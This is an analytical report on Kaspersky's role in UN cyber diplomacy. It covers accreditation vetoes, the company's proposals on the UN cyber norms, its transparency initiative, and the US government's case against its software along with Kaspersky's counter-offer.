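The Global Mechanism kept the single-state veto but made its use more visible. The Chair now sends whatever she learns about an objection to all member states, whereas her predecessor had to share it only if asked. She can then consult the states concerned for up to three months, and must report to the next plenary, where others can respond. States can still admit the applicant by consensus, but only if the objecting state drops its objection. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), who both work for organisations that states blocked in this round, point out in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that the applicant has no formal appeal.

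Successful applicants keep their accreditation for the rest of a five-year cycle. They can attend plenaries and review conferences and speak in a session for stakeholders. They can also speak after states at other points if the Chair allows it and time remains. The Secretariat takes applications every year, so unsuccessful organisations can reapply. Anyone can send written comments for publication on the website.

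The first window ran from 7 to 30 April 2026, and eight states objected by the deadline of noon on 20 May. The Chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, invited all eight to meet the organisations they had blocked. On 20 July she told the plenary that none had changed its position.

Published counts of the round disagree:

| Source | Applicants | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| EU, written statement | 70 | 43 |
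| EU, as delivered in the plenary | 70 | 50 |
| Netherlands, in the plenary | 92 | 50, of which 43 by one state |
| Hakmeh and Kaspar | 92 | 50, of which 43 by Russia |

The written version is *EU Statement* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Its figure of 43 matches the number of Russian objections, so it may leave out objections by other states. The lower number of applicants probably excludes organisations with consultative status, which the Secretariat also included in the list it sent to states. In that case, 50 of 92 is the best figure for the whole round, and states vetoed more than half of all applicants, up from about a third in 2022. Global Partners Digital (2022) attributed the vetoes that year to Ukraine and Russia.

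Britain told the plenary that six of the organisations Russia blocked had taken part in the OEWG with accreditation. Kiribati, which has few experts of its own and relies on outside partners, made perhaps the best argument for explaining objections. Its delegate said that "silence costs the rest of us a great deal" and that a state could often resolve a concern if it knew what the concern was.

Russia complained in turn that other states had blocked Russian organisations, though some were admitted. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that promotes a UN convention on information security, received approval on 1 June. Earlier vetoes are evidently not permanent, since MGIMO, FIRST and Chatham House all spoke in July as accredited organisations, four years after they were vetoed.

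The United Nations transcript of the 22 July stakeholder session lists the 14 accredited organisations that spoke, and Kaspersky is not among them. It is unclear whether the company applied. Its absence from the list is weak evidence either way, because accredited organisations had to ask to speak, and NAIIS is not listed either.

### The thematic groups

Kaspersky could take part in the thematic groups, due to meet in December 2026, even without accreditation. The groups are informal, so an objection does not bar a stakeholder from them, though states were still arguing about this in July, as they had in March. Britain supported Canada's position by citing an informal OEWG meeting in May 2024 that organisations without accreditation attended and contributed to.

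China sided with Iran, saying that if the thematic groups followed looser rules than the plenary, states would take their results less seriously and the groups might become "nothing more than a workshop". Iran added that expert briefers should come only from accredited organisations. The text published by UNODA supports Canada's position, since its accreditation provision covers "substantive plenary sessions and review conferences" and does not mention the thematic groups.

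This dispute is awkward for Kaspersky because of its principle of political neutrality. Shlychkova and Ochepovsky wrote of "approval" for stakeholders who want to contribute to the thematic groups, while Canada and its allies hold that ordinary participants need no approval. Shlychkova and Ochepovsky may have been thinking of the expert briefers, whom states nominate to a pool. To brief a group in that role, Kaspersky would need a government to nominate it.

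### Bodies with other rules of entry

Kaspersky has meanwhile joined two international organisations where Ukraine's objection alone could not block it. In 2025 it became a member of the ITU's development sector, which helps countries extend digital access, build skills and improve regulation. Ochepovsky's *Kaspersky and ITU-D Sector Membership* does not name the government that gave the required approval, but it was most likely Russia.

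The company began contributing to an ITU working group on child online protection in 2024, before it joined the ITU. Ochepovsky writes that membership has greatly increased its opportunities to cooperate with the agency. In 2025 it attended the ITU's regulators' symposium in Riyadh and its development conference in Baku, for which more than 2,000 people had registered. At these events it met the head of the ITU's development bureau and the leaders of several national regulators. It offers the agency training for security specialists, material for parents and teachers, and a careers test meant to attract young women to cybersecurity.

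The Digital Cooperation Organization, founded in 2020 to promote the digital economy, has 16 member states, which do not include Ukraine or the United States. Kaspersky (2026) announced on 2 April that it had become an observer and was the first cybersecurity company to join. The organisation had announced the partnership two months earlier at its general assembly in Kuwait. The organisation and its members decide on admission, but Kaspersky did not say in its announcement who made the decision.

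To take part in the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting in Geneva on information technology and development, a company only has to get a session onto the programme. The ITU and three other UN bodies organise the forum and build the programme from proposals sent to an open consultation, according to ITU's *Agenda and Programme* (2026). Kaspersky held a 45-minute session there on small-business cybersecurity on 7 July 2026. ITU's *Promoting and enhancing cybersecurity among small and medium-sized enterprises* (2026) lists as panellists Sergey Lozhkin, a Kaspersky research head, and Charles Odii, who runs Nigeria's agency for small businesses.

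Kaspersky's outcome document warns that AI is making phishing and malware campaigns easier to prepare and adapt. It recommends that governments, international organisations and technology vendors give small firms more training and easier access to security products designed for them, which Kaspersky sells.

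## What Kaspersky asks of states and of software vendors

Kaspersky wants states to agree on whom to contact and what information to share when a cyberattack crosses borders. It wants software vendors to let outsiders inspect their work. Few governments would object to either request, but governments do disagree with the company's conclusion that a vendor should be judged by evidence anyone can verify, regardless of its home country.

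### Proposals on the UN norms

Three of the eleven UN cyber norms concern critical infrastructure. States should not damage one another's (norm f), should protect their own (norm g), and should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state under attack (norm h). In its 2020 submission to Australia, Kaspersky recommended the EU's directive on network security as a model for norm g. It particularly liked the directive's clear rules on reporting incidents and the cooperation it set up between computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the national or sectoral teams that handle cyberattacks.

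The company gave a fuller list that February in a consultation on the Paris Call, a French-led declaration of nine principles for security online. It proposed a response team for each sector, minimum security requirements that authorities and industry would draft together, and reporting of incidents above a risk-based threshold. Asked whether such measures should be mandatory, it answered "N/A" and said they were not regulatory, even though the EU directive it praised makes incident reporting compulsory.

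States have not agreed on what infrastructure they are protecting. EU Cyber Direct's *Hurdles to Protecting Global Critical Infrastructure*, a 2020 article that includes Kaspersky's position, compared the comments of 44 states on the first OEWG draft. Some states wrote of "national" infrastructure and others of "transnational" or "supranational" infrastructure, mostly without defining the terms. A company whose network crosses several borders therefore can't tell which government expects it to report. The article also calls for states to clarify what makes a request for help "appropriate" under norm (h).

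Norm (i) concerns supply chain integrity. Kaspersky asked Australia to support frameworks for the "technical and institutional evaluation" of vendors and offered its own Global Transparency Initiative as an example.

On norm (j), which covers the reporting of vulnerabilities, Kaspersky praised the disclosure policies of Australia and the Netherlands and the British and Singaporean programmes that pay people for finding flaws. It also wanted researchers to be safe from lawsuits. Its most demanding request, made in its Paris Call answers, was for a government "equities process", a procedure for deciding whether officials tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for their own hacking.

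Under norm (k), states should not attack other countries' emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks. Kaspersky's submission to Australia makes no proposal on this norm, which is surprising for a company that sells incident response. The submission mentions the teams only as partners for sharing information.

The company was also cautious about attributing attacks. It told Australia that hackers increasingly plant false clues, and cited Olympic Destroyer, an attack in which the hackers forged parts of their malware to resemble another group's work. As a remedy, it proposed that companies and government agencies exchange technical data on trusted platforms. Some of its examples were its own products and services, including a threat-information portal with a free package for police.

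Other companies asked for bolder steps from states. In DFAT's *Public Consultation* (2020), the Australian foreign ministry's compilation of responses, Microsoft urged governments to explain publicly how an attack violates the norms. In its entries, Kaspersky asks states to publish their cyber strategies and programme budgets, but it doesn't ask them to accuse anyone. This probably suits Kaspersky because it has customers in rival countries.

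Kaspersky presses states to say how international law applies online, but leaves the interpretation to them. It pointed out to Australia that France regards a hostile cyber operation against French systems as a violation of sovereignty, while Britain does not treat sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace. It asked Australia to state its own view on sovereignty, intervention and attribution. In the Paris Call consultation, it also wanted the UN to take up international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict).

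### A hospital attack across three countries

Kazakova gave the Russian International Affairs Council an example to explain the company's main practical proposal. Ransomware locks doctors and patients out of the systems of a hospital in country A. The maker of the affected software is in country B, a firm that could help with recovery is in country C, and the hospital doesn't know whom to contact first.

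She proposed a global mechanism built on national contact points and closer cooperation between CERTs. She did not set out a procedure, but it would have to run roughly like this:

1. The hospital reports the attack to the CERT or national contact point in country A.
2. That contact asks its counterpart in B to reach the software maker, which can say whether a fix exists.
3. It asks its counterpart in C to help bring in the response firm.
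4. The three countries' CERTs circulate the technical traces of the attack, so that other hospitals can look for them.

The first step is the weakest. Kazakova expected many operators to call their security vendor, some to call the police or a national agency, and some to call nobody for fear of losing money or reputation. A contact network can't help with an attack that nobody reports, which is presumably why Kaspersky also wants reporting rules.

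The UN has since built part of this with a global directory of contact points, opened in May 2024, in which states can voluntarily list diplomatic and technical contacts. Country A can look up whom to call in B and C, provided they have joined. But the directory connects governments, whereas Kazakova wanted information to pass among states, CERTs "and companies, where needed". The software maker and the response firm still depend on their governments to involve them, and being listed does not oblige a government to help.

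A directory also cannot make the parties trust each other. If country A were the United States and the response firm were Kaspersky, the hospital could take the firm's advice, because the US sales ban exempts purely informational incident response. But the hospital could not buy Kaspersky's software to clean its machines.

### What the Geneva Dialogue expects of vendors

The norms are written for states, but Kaspersky argued in the Paris Call consultation that companies should follow them too. It listed four minimum duties: apply security standards, share threat information, protect the supply chain, and encourage responsible disclosure of flaws while fixing the serious ones.

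The Geneva Dialogue has worked out similar duties in more detail. Radunović's *Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behavior in Cyberspace* lists good practices that the Dialogue's industry partners collected in 2020. Under these practices, a vendor should consider in advance how someone might attack its product, check the components it takes from others, write code securely, and have a process for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them. It also needs an organisational culture that supports this work.

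The first edition of the Geneva Dialogue's *Geneva Manual on Responsible State Behaviour* (2023) applies norms (i) and (j) to companies, researchers and civil society. It offers guidance and records where participants agree or disagree, without trying to reach consensus. Radunović of DiploFoundation presented an early draft at the Kyoto IGF, according to Digital Watch's *ICT vulnerabilities* (2023), a machine-made transcript. Participants agreed that no single organisation fully controls a supply chain, so responsibility for security has to be shared. They also wanted universally accepted rules for supply chains.

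The draft left some of the hardest questions open. It did not settle whether manufacturers must list every component of their software, or whether a vendor must fix the free open-source code it builds on and contribute the fixes back to the project. It also left open whether anyone can trust a national authority with news of an unpatched flaw when the same state may want to exploit it. This last question is especially awkward for Kaspersky because American officials worry about what it might have to tell Moscow.

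It is hard to tell what Kaspersky itself contributed to this work, because Radunović credits results to the group. Digital Watch's *Security of digital products* reports that Kazakova, who then worked for Kaspersky, spoke at the 2020 IGF about the Dialogue's work on common definitions of terms such as "security-by-design" and "trustworthiness". By the Kyoto meeting, she was moderating the Dialogue's session for DiploFoundation.

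Kaspersky co-chaired the Paris Call's working group on supply chain security with Cigref, an association of large French companies. The group had more than 30 members from government, industry, academia and civil society. It published its proposals after six months of discussion, according to Global Security Mag's *Paris Call Working Group 6* (2021).

### The Global Transparency Initiative

Kaspersky started the Global Transparency Initiative in late 2017, soon after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products. Kaspersky presents the initiative as a model for other vendors.

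Visitors to Kaspersky's review centres can read the source code, software updates and threat detection rules, and see what types of information the products send to the Kaspersky Security Network, the company's cloud service. They can also rebuild a program from the source code and compare it with the version customers receive. Without this comparison, a dishonest company could show visitors clean code and ship something else. In early 2020 the centres were in Zurich and Madrid, with Kuala Lumpur and São Paulo to follow.

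Kaspersky moved the processing and storage of threat-related data, such as suspicious files from customers' machines, to Switzerland. By 2024 this included data from North American users. A server's location limits which police force can seize it but doesn't determine who can log in from elsewhere.

One of the "Big Four" accountancy firms carried out a SOC 2 audit, a standard examination of a company's internal controls, to check how Kaspersky protects the development and release of its antivirus databases from unauthorised changes. Kaspersky also obtained certification under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Such audits test whether a company follows sound procedures and do not search for hidden functions in the product.

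Kaspersky pays up to $100,000 for reports of the most critical vulnerabilities and has promised not to sue researchers who look for them. It also trains governments, universities and companies to assess supply-chain risks.

A recent comparison of Kaspersky with other vendors is moderately favourable to it. The *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* covers 14 business security products. AMTSO, an association for the testing of security software, dates it to 5 December 2025. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, carried out the study with a business school and a law firm. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce commissioned it and presumably paid for it. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Study Highlights Transparency and Data Practices in Leading Cybersecurity Products* describes a legal review of licence agreements and vendors' public information, combined with a technical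 analysis of telemetry, the data that products send back to their makers.

Kaspersky (2026) announced that it "leads" in this assessment and was one of the most transparent vendors. But Kaspersky's *Calculation methodology for the whitepaper "Protection beyond detection"* states that the study does not rank products. By its own count, Kaspersky exceeded the industry baseline in 18 of 60 categories and followed the norm in 39, which leaves three unaccounted for.

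### The American case against the software

In its June 2024 determination, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave three main reasons for thinking Russia could use Kaspersky's products to harm the United States. It did not dispute that the products detect malware well, but considered this irrelevant.

Kaspersky is under Russian jurisdiction, and Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the security services. The Commerce Department noted that Kaspersky did not dispute its obligation to comply with FSB requests. The department relied partly on a 2017 report written for the Department of Homeland Security by Peter Maggs, an American specialist in Russian law. Maggs explained that companies like Kaspersky might also have to install FSB-supplied equipment for obtaining information stored on computers.

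Antivirus software also runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from which it can reach everything on the machine. The Kaspersky Security Network collects suspicious files according to indicators that the company can change daily. The department argued that someone could write those indicators to look for sensitive documents instead of malware. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia see only aggregated data or data they can't attribute to an individual. The department answered that company leaders could change this policy at will, and that the licence agreement lets the company collect device identifiers and location data, which could identify a user.

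Finally, Kaspersky controls the updates. It could send malicious code to a chosen customer or delay protection against a particular attack. The department added that the company wouldn't need to plant malware, because it knows which machines run which software and often learns of new flaws before the public does. Russian hackers could use that information to break in themselves.

None of this requires proof that Kaspersky has done anything wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security did base its Entity List decision on Kaspersky's alleged cooperation with Russian authorities, but it gave no details in its announcement.

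### Kaspersky's counter-offer

Kaspersky (2024) replied the next day that the department had relied on "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" instead of evaluating its products. It said it had offered a system for a trusted third party to verify their security.

Kaspersky's *A shield of trust*, published a month later, describes the offer. People in the United States or a close ally would control American users' data, and staff elsewhere would have restricted access to it. The company already runs one of its services in Saudi Arabia this way. An outside reviewer would check that the data sent to Kaspersky contained no protected personal information. The company would also hire local teams to analyse malware and write detection rules.

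The most ambitious part of the proposal would have an independent organisation, reporting to the local regulator, review updates. It would hold the full source code, its history and a copy of the system that turns the code into finished programs. In the strictest version, no update would reach a customer's machine until the organisation had approved and digitally signed it. At a review centre, by contrast, an inspector can see the code but cannot block its release.

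The offer would reduce some of the department's risks much more than others:

| Risk | Visit to a review centre | Strictest version of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden function in the product | May find it, but a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake | Same limit, but the reviewer can block what it finds |
| Malicious update to one customer | Little help, since the visitor may never see that update | Strong protection if every update needs a signature |
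| Detection rules that search for documents | A visitor can read the rules, which change daily | The reviewer sees new rules and the data they bring in |
| Misuse of data on the company's servers | None | Local control helps if staff in Russia really have no access |
| Protection withheld from a customer | None | Little, though local teams could write some rules themselves |
| Tips to hackers about unpatched flaws | None | Almost none, because knowledge leaves no trace in the code |
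| An order from the Russian state | None | The order stays binding but becomes harder to carry out secretly |

Blocking updates until they are reviewed also delays protection. New malicious files appear so quickly that a reviewer would need very fast automated tools to avoid leaving customers exposed. The company suggested that review could instead cover only selected components. This would be quicker, but an attacker inside the company would then use the unreviewed ones.

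Kaspersky says the Americans "simply ignored" the proposal, but according to the official record, the department received the company's written response on 3 January 2024, asked for more information six days later and got it on 12 January. It then rejected the measures, individually and in combination. Its main objections were that staff in Russia would still have access, that flaws could enter during development abroad, and that nothing prevented the company from withholding updates. Kaspersky itself also complains that officials examined the proposal "to find an excuse to reject it", which is a different accusation.

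Outsiders can't easily tell whether the examination was fair. The detailed assessment is in an appendix that the department keeps confidential because it contains Kaspersky's business information. The company could presumably agree to publish more of it.

### Evidence or origin

Kaspersky is right that its origin largely decided the American case. Deep access and control of updates are normal for antivirus software. Sybille Regensberger's foreword to the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* describes the "unprecedented access" that security products in general have. In the determination, Kaspersky stands out because Russia can give it orders. By that reasoning, any antivirus firm run from Moscow would probably fail, however good its code.

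But a vendor's origin still matters. An inspection shows what a product does now, while the department was asking what a government could make the company do in the future. Kaspersky has accepted part of this argument. In *Assessing the trustworthiness of ICT supply chains*, it complained that non-technical aspects of trust, including a vendor's "regulatory and corporate environment", received too little attention, and it supported experts who wanted policymakers to define clear criteria for them. Russian law on cooperation with the FSB is surely part of Kaspersky's regulatory environment.

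Both sides can cite the UN's guidance. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*, government experts recommended in 2021 that states assess supply-chain risk through "comprehensive, transparent, objective and impartial frameworks". That supports Kaspersky's complaint about a confidential assessment under rules that name Russia a "foreign adversary" in advance. But the guidance also allows for safeguarding national security, and it does not advise states to disregard the laws a vendor must obey.

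Governments can also vary the answer by customer. According to British guidance republished in ACCA's *Use of Russian technology products and services*, officials in 2017 advised national security departments against Russian products such as Kaspersky's. An intelligence target has more to fear from the FSB than a small business does, and the small business may reasonably care more about ransomware. Australia, which had sought Kaspersky's advice on the norms, later barred its products from government systems but not from private use. The two decisions are compatible, since a government can consult a company on policy without running its software.
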